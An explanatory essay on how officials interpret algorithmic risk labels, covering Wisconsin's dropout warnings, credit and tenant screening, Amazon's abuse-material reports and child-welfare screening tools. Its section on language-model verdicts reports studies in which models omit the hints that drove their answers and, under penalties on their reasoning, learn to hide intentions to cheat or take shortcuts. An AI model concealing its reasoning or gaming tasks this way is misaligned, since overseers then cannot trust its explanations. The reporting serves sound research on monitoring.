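The labels also changed for reasons unrelated to the pupils. When the state introduced a new exam, the margins of error for the preliminary 2016–17 scores grew, which moved pupils out of the red and green categories and into yellow. The exams were cancelled in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so the next scores for eighth-graders relied on tests they had taken in sixth grade. The department disclosed both changes in notes on its website, but an error rate from an earlier year would not have reflected either.

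### For whom it was wrong

The Markup reported that the label was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. White students were more likely to graduate than non-White students with the same score, so a red label based on that score was more often wrong for a White student.

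Both can be true if The Markup's comparison concerns false positive rates, as with groups A and B above. In Wisconsin, 71 per cent of Black pupils and 82 per cent of Hispanic pupils graduated on time in 2022, compared with 94 per cent of White pupils. A larger share of Black and Hispanic pupils therefore presumably had scores in the red range, including many who went on to graduate.

How the two findings matter depends on what a red label does to a child. If it mostly lowers teachers' expectations, the harm falls on the Black and Hispanic pupils who would have graduated anyway. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students from the Milwaukee suburb of Cudahy, wrote about this in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). They had learned of the system only when Feathers contacted them, and Newton thought the words "high risk" discouraged struggling students. If the label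 brings extra help, the harm falls instead on non-White pupils ranked below White pupils with the same real risk. Perdomo and colleagues worried about this second harm but could not tell whether DEWS had widened the gap in graduation rates.

The department rejected the charge of racism. A spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems", and that the state needed such tools because of inequality in those systems.

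### What staff knew and did

Educators told The Markup that they had received little training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" recalled Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district. The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch were important inputs. Perdomo and colleagues give a more favourable account, noting that the department helped organise on-site training and maintained extensive online materials.

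The guide recommended that schools deal with red-labelled pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) criticises the department for giving no prescriptive guidelines on acting on the scores. It also points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. Those schools could not have identified violent pupils even from error-free predictions of late graduation.

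### Whether the label helped pupils graduate

Pupils with a red label were already at greater risk than the rest, so comparing the two groups would not show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a threshold. A pupil whose score plus margin was 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got a yellow label, although the two were practically alike. If pupils just below the threshold graduated more often than the trend in scores would suggest, the label is the most likely explanation.

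The analysis covered 1,888 pupils within one point of the line between yellow and red, in districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year. Moving from yellow to red was associated with a rise of 4.8 percentage points in on-time graduation. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. For the line between green and yellow, the estimate was a rise of 2.2 points, and the interval also included zero.

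The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that they showed DEWS had no effect on graduation for students labelled high risk. That is too strong, because the best estimate is a sizeable benefit, although the data cannot rule out no effect. García Mathewson (2023) more accurately wrote in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the label may not have helped.

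The comparison would also miss any help that pupils at 78.4 and 78.6 both received, as they might if a school worked down its list by score. Perdomo and colleagues therefore tested whether the DEWS scores helped to predict graduation beyond the information used to calculate them, as they might if schools were acting on the scores. This test was also inconclusive. A randomised trial they cite, run in 73 schools in three other Midwestern states, found that a year with an early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

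The uncertain benefit mattered legally because the model used race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told García Mathewson that a government may treat people differently by race only in a way narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is such an interest, but it is a weak justification for using race if the labels do not keep students from dropping out.

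Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed labels for individual children. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and average test scores. Of the 11 per cent of pupils the full model ranked as most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of the equivalent group chosen by the model without individual data. If an intervention adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone in this range, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates. The argument depends on that assumption and on Wisconsin's segregation, which concentrates the pupils at risk in a few poor urban districts. Targeting without individual data also misses struggling children in good schools, as the researchers acknowledge. But a label on a school can lead to changes that a label on one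 child cannot, such as smaller classes or better buildings.

The state has since stopped issuing the labels. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system on readiness for college and work, and would withdraw their data from 12 October 2023. It advised schools to rely on local data instead. In August 2026 its website still described the future of both systems as under evaluation. If the department revived DEWS, it would need to measure the error rates again. On-time graduation reached 92 per cent in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. With a likelihood ratio of 4, that change in the base rate alone would lower the share of red labels that proved correct from about 31 to about 26 per cent.

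## What the recipient cannot check without the inputs and the model's details

Even accurate, up-to-date error rates describe how a tool performs over many cases, and an official with one person's file also wants to know whether something has gone wrong in that one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out in symbols where that can happen. An authority that has settled on a threshold τ wants to act on a person when

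p(x) > τ,

where x is the facts about the person and p(x) is the true probability of the outcome given those facts. In practice it acts when

p̂(x̃) > τ,

where x̃ is the facts as somebody recorded them and p̂ is the estimate from the model that the producer happened to build. If the record is wrong or the model is poor, the two conditions can disagree. The notation also takes for granted which facts go into x and which outcome p refers to, and the recipient of a bare label can be mistaken about either.

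### Wrong and uninformative records

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sells reports on people to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began offering an extra check against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally unlawful to do business. When the dispute in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2021) arose, the software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on the list. If both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report.

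In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez agreed a price for a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman then told him it would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent did not mention the alert. TransUnion told him in a separate letter a day later that his name was a potential match, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico.

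TransUnion had made a similar mistake before. In a dissent about who should be allowed to sue, Justice Clarence Thomas described how the company had matched Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, to a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won, and the appeals court called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". TransUnion responded by requiring names to match exactly and changing "match" to "potential match", but it still did not compare birth dates. The softer wording did little to help Ramirez. The list is kept by a Treasury office called OFAC, and the alert on the dealership's report read "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE".

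That alert was literally true, but it could still be weak evidence. Suppose 50 law-abiding people share a name with one person on the list, and all 51 are equally likely to turn up at a dealership. The alert then points to the listed person about 2 per cent of the time. Comparing dates of birth would settle almost every such case. If births are spread evenly over 60 years, only about one pair of people in 22,000 shares a full date of birth. The dealership could not tell from the alert that TransUnion had not compared dates of birth, and a salesman might reasonably have assumed that a credit agency would have done so.

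Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 could claim damages for the inaccuracy, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses during the period the case covered. The Court found no concrete harm to the other 6,332, whose false alerts had stayed in the company's own files. Under this ruling, a person generally cannot claim damages in federal court over a wrong label until a recipient has seen it.

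A record can also belong to the right person and mean much less than its label suggests. Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut apartment building run by WinnResidential. In April 2016 she asked to move to a larger apartment there so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. WinnResidential checked him with CrimSAFE, a screening product from CoreLogic, which returned "Record(s) Found". The building's manager told Arroyo that the application had failed. She did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and in April 2017 she found out that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential allowed Mikhail to move in that June, fourteen months after the refusal and ten days after a hearing on her discrimination complaint.

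The landlord, not CoreLogic, had removed the details. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), each landlord chooses which offences CrimSAFE looks for, whether it includes charges as well as convictions, and how many years it goes back. CrimSAFE shows every new user the full record by default, but the landlord, WinnResidential, had changed the settings so that only its management could see it. It feared that leasing commissions would sway the decisions of on-site staff who earned them. That is a reasonable argument for having a manager decide, but here an agent who could see only two words announced a refusal. The report's standard message was to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant", which the agent could not do alone.

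WinnResidential later said in a legal filing that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports, although its own managers could have opened the evidence. At Toeslagen, the information was also lost inside the organisation that had to decide, but the reviewers there had no say in this.

Arroyo and a Connecticut fair housing group sued CoreLogic, arguing among other things that screening by criminal record shuts out a disproportionate share of Hispanic and African American applicants. On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic, holding that it had not caused the refusal, since WinnResidential had chosen which records counted, who could see them and what to do about them. The judges also reversed a finding that CoreLogic had broken credit reporting law by asking Arroyo for a power of attorney that her son was unable to give, because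 in their view she had never supplied a valid copy of the certificate that made her his conservator. Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential. The court's view of who decided makes sense, but the ruling gives a company that supplies accurate records little legal reason to care whether the person at the front desk sees them.

### Evidence counted twice

An official who knows that every record is accurate can still make a mistake by not knowing which records the model used. In a population with a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds of the outcome are 1:9. A "high risk" label with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 8:9, a probability of 47 per cent. The official then finds an arrest in the file. Arrests are three times as common among people with the outcome as among people without it, so the official multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 24:9, or 73 per cent. If the model already used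 the arrest, the official has counted it twice.

An official who receives only a risk label can't check whether the model already used a person's arrest. If it did, an official who treats the arrest as additional evidence of risk counts it twice. Ignoring the arrest isn't safe either, because the model may not have used it.

| | Official adds the arrest | Official ignores the arrest |
|---|---|---|
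| Model did not use it | 73%, right | 47%, too low |
| Model used it | 73%, too high | 47%, about right |

The difference can change the decision, because an official who considers a false alarm as bad as a miss should act above 50 per cent, and so would act on the person at 73 per cent but not at 47. The label does not show which row of the table applies. In Allegheny County, for example, the screening tool uses jail records, so a call screener who becomes more worried after learning that a parent has been in jail is reacting to something the score already includes.

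A label is coarser than a score, so the arrest may still help the official distinguish between people who share a label. The arrest would add nothing if the official had the exact score and the model had made full use of the arrest. With only the label, the official needs to multiply the odds by a ratio calculated among flagged people. If 60 per cent of flagged people with the outcome have an arrest, and 50 per cent of flagged people without it, that ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises from 47 to 52 per cent. The ratio of 3 no longer applies once the official has taken the label into account, because it came from the whole population.

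A list of inputs would prevent the most obvious errors but not all of them. Suppose the model did not use the arrest but did use a missed rent payment, and the person missed the payment because the arrest put them in a cell overnight. The two facts look like separate evidence but largely reflect the same event. The figure of 73 per cent is right only if the arrest adds information that was not already in the model's inputs.

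The same mistake is bigger when the second piece of evidence is another label. If two tools each have a likelihood ratio of 8 and are independent, their warnings together raise the odds to 64:9, a probability of 88 per cent. If both rely on the same records and always agree, the second warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 47 per cent. An official who sees warnings from two systems will naturally feel that one confirms the other.

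### Arrest in place of crime

A model learns to predict an outcome its developers had records of, which is often not the outcome people care about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) calls this problem label bias, where "label" means the recorded outcome that a model learns from. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but developers have records only of arrests and convictions. Health systems want to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but they can count only spending, and a patient who can't get to a doctor costs little even if they are very ill.

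Using arrests as a substitute, or proxy, for crime can do harm because police do not make arrests at random. Random noise alone would do little. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and, among people who delivered drugs, arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure how fast people drove, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after allowing for actual speeding.

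Unequal detection rates can reverse a prediction, as an invented example shows. Two men each have three past arrests. The first lives where police detect half of all offences, so he has probably committed about 6. The second lives where they detect a tenth, so he has probably committed about 30. Suppose similar men commit 10 offences on average in either neighbourhood, and that people tend to move halfway back towards the average. We would then expect the first man to commit 8 further offences and the second to commit 20. But because police detect half of the first man's offences and a tenth of the second's, we would expect 4 arrests for the first man and 2 for the second.

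A model that uses where the men live will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, so he gets the higher risk score although he is likely to commit fewer than half as many crimes as the second. A cruder model that uses only the three arrests gives both men the same score, which is also wrong, but less so. In this case, the extra input makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

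Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the other inputs and Z the input in question. If Z enters the model's prediction linearly and

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X),

then leaving Z out predicts Y at least as well, measured by average squared error. Put less formally, developers should drop an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more of the proxy but less of the real thing, or the reverse. The second covariance is easy to compute from records. The first involves the real outcome, which is usually the very thing that nobody has recorded, so developers have to assume its sign.

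For this reason, the researchers had to simulate the true offences even when they used real data, 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Whether to leave neighbourhood out depends on how much it affects crime, so they tried a range of assumptions about that effect. In their simplest model, leaving it out helped when the effect was weak. If the effect is strong, including neighbourhood can be the better choice. The paper shows that the usual defence of a large model, that more data cannot hurt, fails when the target is a proxy, but it does not prove that risk tools should ignore where people live.

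Error rates sent with the label would not expose this problem. A producer who tests a tool on arrests will count the first man's high score as a success when the police arrest him. A recipient can have correct figures for the tool's sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio and still draw the wrong conclusion, unless the producer discloses that these figures refer to arrests.

### Equally good models that disagree

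Building a model involves many choices, such as the type of model, how strongly to discourage complicated patterns, and the training settings. Different choices often produce models that are about equally accurate overall but classify some people differently. This is called predictive multiplicity. For example, two models can each misclassify 20 people in 100 without misclassifying the same 20.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how often models with similar accuracy give different predictions for the same person. They used the Broward County data that ProPublica had published with its investigation of COMPAS, and looked for simple models whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of the best one they could find. Switching from the best model to one of these alternatives could change the prediction for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent,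 at least one alternative gave a different prediction from the best model.

The second figure is less alarming than it sounds. It counts everybody whom any rival model would have classified differently, including models that developers were unlikely to choose, and the researchers searched deliberately for disagreement. Many of these people presumably had scores near the threshold, where any small change flips the result. The 17 per cent figure is harder to dismiss because it means that an agency could replace its model and change the result for about one person in six, while its published accuracy barely changed.

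For some people, the label partly reflects the developer's choices, though it looks like a finding about the person alone. Freiesleben and colleagues list conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models as one reason an authority should reconsider. An official cannot tell from the label whether such models conflict about a given person. The score would help a little, because models are more likely to disagree about a person just over the threshold than about one far above it, but only the producer can run the rival models to check.

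### Amazon's million reports

Sometimes the recipient isn't told where the material came from. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Its software compared a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file with those of known images of child sexual abuse. Amazon removed the matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse that Congress set up to take such reports and pass them to the police. By the end of the year Amazon had reported 1,098,047 possible instances.

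NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg News investigation, Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, complained that the reports gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without those details, NCMEC could not have an image taken down, and the police could not look for the victim or the offender. Amazon replied that it did not have them because of how it sourced the data. NCMEC repeated the point in its 31 March statement, *The Work Never Stops* (2026), writing that the 1.1 million reports "contained no actionable information".

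McNulty told Bloomberg that other companies had sent details the police could use, though in far fewer reports, so it was possible to supply the information. An NCMEC official described those reports as "a handful". That was too low if NCMEC was right in March to count more than 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data from companies other than Amazon. Amazon's explanation also seems to differ from one that NCMEC gave Congress. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC quotes an Amazon representative as telling it that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

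Without the missing details, recipients also could not tell what kind of material was being reported. NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and companies tick it for several reasons, including that they found an image in training data or that a user tried to generate one. Amazon ticked it on about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. When the figure came out that July, the *New York Times* took it as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the publicity for a Senate bill cited the article. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out that, by Amazon's own account, none of those reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it took six months and two journalists to establish this. She blames both Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences, and NCMEC, which had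 known for at least a year that the checkbox was ambiguous.

Nearly all the reports turned out to be wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. NCMEC wrote to Pfefferkorn that it had only just learned of this. It could hardly have found out itself, because the reports did not include the file or even its hash. In a letter to the committee's chairman on 22 April, Amazon (2026) said its staff had since reviewed the detections and found 99.60 per cent to be false positives. It had retracted 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376.

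One report in 251 was correct, but the scanning software could still have had a very low false positive rate. If "billions" of files means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one innocent file in 1,800. Real material was so rare among the files that even this rate produced far more false reports than correct ones.

The threshold was also reasonable for its first purpose, cleaning training data. A company should remove anything that looks remotely suspicious from its training set, because losing a harmless picture matters very little and keeping an abuse image is very bad. Reporting a suspected crime is a different decision, since each false report takes up the time of people who are looking for children in danger. Amazon used the same threshold for both decisions, and NCMEC could not see where it was set.

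The lack of detail mattered most for the 4,376 correct reports, because nobody outside Amazon could distinguish them from the rest. In April the company gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for these reports, so at least some of the information it had described as unavailable in January was recoverable. By August people were checking detections before Amazon reported them, and the company was sending source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

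### Verdicts and reasons from language models

An agency can also give a case file to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and ask whether anything in the file is suspicious. The model may return a one-word verdict or add a page of reasons. The verdict depends on the file, the model's version and the prompt, which is the set of instructions the agency wrote, but the recipient cannot see the version or the prompt in the answer.

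A model's error rate can depend heavily on its version and its prompt. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, though the product name stayed the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy. These models are old and weak by current standards, so the effects may not be as large in newer ones. Even so, an error rate that a producer measured with one version and one prompt is evidence about that combination and may not hold for another.

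Written reasons can show an official which facts produced the label, which the other tools in this section could not, but only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what drove the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving two models multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an official cannot assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

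If an earlier caseworker noted in the case file that the family "seems evasive", that remark could tip a model towards "suspicious" while the written reasons discuss a gap in the income records. The official would check the records, find the gap and be satisfied.

Planted hints are a severe test, however, and other research has found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. When a model answers "yes" to both and gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments do not show what decided the answers. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before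 answering, although the same model mentioned the planted hints only a quarter of the time. The two results are compatible, because contradictory answers reveal only one kind of unfaithfulness. If a stray remark influenced a model in the same direction every time, the paired questions would not detect it.

Training can also make the reasons less complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly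 applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if an agency had a model trained to stop citing applicants' nationality in its explanations, nationality might disappear from the reasons but still affect the verdicts.

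A better check is to delete the caseworker's remark from the file, run the same version of the model with the same prompt several times, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the remark mattered, even if the reasons don't mention it. The remark may also have mattered in combination with something else, in which case deleting it alone might not change the verdict. An official who receives only the verdict and the reasons cannot run this test, because it requires the original file, the prompt and a version of the model that the supplier may have withdrawn.

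## How officials act on a bare label

An official who cannot check a label still has to decide whether to act on it. The label's wording affects that decision. Psychologists have found this by describing the same person's risk to some readers in words and to others in numbers.

### Words and numbers

In *Same Score, Different Message*, Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on the Static-99R, a ten-item checklist for predicting whether a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. Each person also read a description of an offender who had scored either 1 or 6. Some readers were told the man's risk category, some how his risk compared with that of other offenders, and some what share of men with his score had reoffended. Whether he had scored 1 or 6 made the most difference to readers who were told the category. One possible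 reason is that a category like "high" already includes a comparison with the average. Even a score of 6 goes with a reoffending rate well below 50 per cent, which may not look high to someone who does not know the average rate.

A category can therefore convey a producer's message where a number would not, but readers disagree about what the message is. For *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton and colleagues (2008) surveyed 60 forensic clinicians, who did not agree on how much risk the usual terms described. Jurors disagree too. In Texas, a jury can commit a sex offender for treatment after his sentence if it finds, among other things, that he is likely to reoffend. For *How Likely Is "Likely to Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014) asked people who had served on such juries what "likely"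 meant. Just over half thought that a 1 per cent chance was enough, and about four in five thought that 15 per cent was. Under the rule that derives a threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is, someone who acts at 1 per cent treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while someone who acts only from 15 per cent treats it as nearly six times as bad.

A producer that sends a probability instead of a label can still sway the decision by how it words the probability. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) asked people to decide whether to commit a patient. Participants generally chose commitment when told the patient had a 26 per cent probability of violence, and release when told the same patient had a 74 per cent probability of no violence. The effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk.

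In all the experiments with invented cases, readers had little information besides the statement of risk. An experienced official with a detailed file might be harder to sway.

### Defendants on either side of a cut-off

In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Bo Cowgill compared defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS risk scores were nearly the same but fell on different sides of the line between "low" and "medium", or between "medium" and "high". He used the same kind of design as the study of Wisconsin's dropout labels. Defendants just above a cut-off spent roughly one to four weeks longer in jail before trial than those just below it. Black defendants' jail time was more sensitive to the cut-offs than white defendants'.

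That is a serious consequence for a very small difference in score. The label may not be the only cause, because a defendant who moves from "low" to "medium" also moves from 4 to 5 on the ten-point scale, and a judge who sees both could be reacting to either. The comparison also covers only people near a cutoff, so it cannot show how the label affects someone in the middle of a band. Nor can it show whether judges who received a probability would have made better decisions.

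### Caseworkers discussing a score

Court records show that officials reacted to a label, but not how they interpreted it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The caseworkers were in Douglas County, Colorado, which had just introduced a tool similar to Allegheny's. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score and videotaped 52 meetings. The 41 surviving recordings cover 207 reports, and the teams could see the score for only some of them.

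The screen displayed a score from 1 to 20 beside the predicted percentage of children with that score who would enter care outside the home within two years. Caseworkers discussed only the score. The county had told them to look at it after they had discussed the report and formed a first view. If the score agreed with that view, they noted this and moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that agreed with the first view.

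Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and added, "I don't know what that means." An 8 was no more help to an undecided team. Although an 8 is near the middle of the ranking, the risk it represents is near the low end. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of entering care, compared with 35 per cent for children with a 20. An 8 was therefore mild evidence against investigating, and showing the percentage beside the score would have made this clear.

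When a score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool. One guessed that a report would score 8. After learning that it had scored 15, the caseworker asked whether the family had a history, heard that it was "not too bad" and stuck with 8. Two teams declined to investigate reports that scored 19, one because the concerns were old and the county had already looked into them, the other because the neglect did not seem serious. Some of these explanations were sound. The tool used only past records, so it could not account for an injury or a divorce described in the new report.

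Other explanations were guesses about a model the caseworkers did not know well. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. A caseworker who discounts a high score because of a father's old conviction is therefore adjusting for a factor the score never included.

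The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some cuts that might have been scratches after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and alerted the colleagues who were already handling an open report about the child. In both cases, the team did more because of the score. The researchers found no association between scores and decisions in a regression, but the estimate is imprecise. With a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could have been anywhere from just over a third as high to nearly twice as high. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

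### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Setting a score aside is sensible when the score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault to examine whether call screeners in Allegheny County set aside the right scores. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of counts of past events, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared the displayed and corrected scores with staff decisions up to December 2017. Their data began before the tool was introduced and covered 11,802 reports that staff were free to investigate or leave alone.

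The tool changed which reports staff investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45 per cent. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for the label "mandatory screen-in", the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But supervisors often overrode the label, and staff investigated only 66 per cent of the reports for which the screen displayed it.

Staff were somewhat less likely to follow a wrong label than a right one, but they still investigated 57 per cent of the families who were labelled only because of the fault. Below the mandatory level, the study found no such clear sign that staff compensated for scores that were too high.

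Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever the screen displayed, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

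Staff did not know about the fault, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). They could still compensate for it because, besides seeing the score, they had taken the call and could open the county databases, where the entries were correct. Someone who read there that a family had six earlier reports would think the family risky even if the software had counted the six as zero. A worker who never looked at the score would have done the same, so the pattern does not prove that staff weighed the score against the records. The shift in which reports they investigated after August 2016 is better evidence that they paid the score some attention.

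De-Arteaga and colleagues worried that this protection might not last. The staff they studied had learned to read raw records before the score existed, and people hired later might depend on the score more. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on reports from December 2016 to December 2019, comparing screeners who had worked before the tool was introduced with those who started afterward. The newer screeners' decisions followed the displayed score more closely. But the researchers found no evidence that experience affected screeners' ability to compensate for wrong scores, perhaps because new staff had the same databases and took the same kind of calls.

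The tool displayed none of the facts behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if they had seen a list of inputs full of zeros, but that a tidy summary might also have convinced them they didn't need to open the records.

### Staff, the tool and racial disparities

Overriding a tool can also introduce prejudice. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions Allegheny staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those the tool alone would have produced. They assumed that relying on the tool alone would mean investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, which is about as many children as staff actually investigated.

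| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, from a score of 15 | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The choice of 15 makes the staff look slightly better against the tool, because almost any other threshold from 10 to 20 would have given the tool a smaller gap. Staff still had a smaller gap than the tool at every threshold in that range. As Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, the county never meant the tool to decide alone, so the comparison is with a policy that nobody adopted. The fall from 11.3 to 9 points is more relevant to what the county did, but it is modest, and it came with a rise of about ten points in the share of both groups investigated. De-Arteaga's team, which selected and counted reports differently, found the overall share steady.

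Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn how staff had narrowed the gap. Most of those who commented said they did not decide by race, though five screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who reports whom. Staff seem to have narrowed the gap mainly by judging each report on facts the score left out. One screener recommended investigating a single mother of four despite a score of 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and untreated dental problems. Any one or two of these would not have been enough. Another wanted to close a report that scored 20 because the child was already in custody and a home visit would have been pointless.

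Staff also believed that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, so they discounted those scores. Black families in the county have more such history on average, so this narrowed the gap even when staff were not trying to. The belief was not entirely accurate, though. Several staff thought that receiving welfare raised a family's score, but according to the county's documentation, receiving benefits went with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. As one supervisor noted, other records that often accompany welfare could still have raised the score.

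The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is partly the wrong test, because staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now as well as whether a court would remove the child within two years. That is fair, but nobody recorded how safe the children were, so the staff's performance is harder to assess.

### A label with a default attached

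Most of this evidence concerns staff who could see a score. Allegheny County's "High-Risk Protocol" is the closest thing in these studies to a bare label, since it replaces the score and makes "investigate" the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the results were good.

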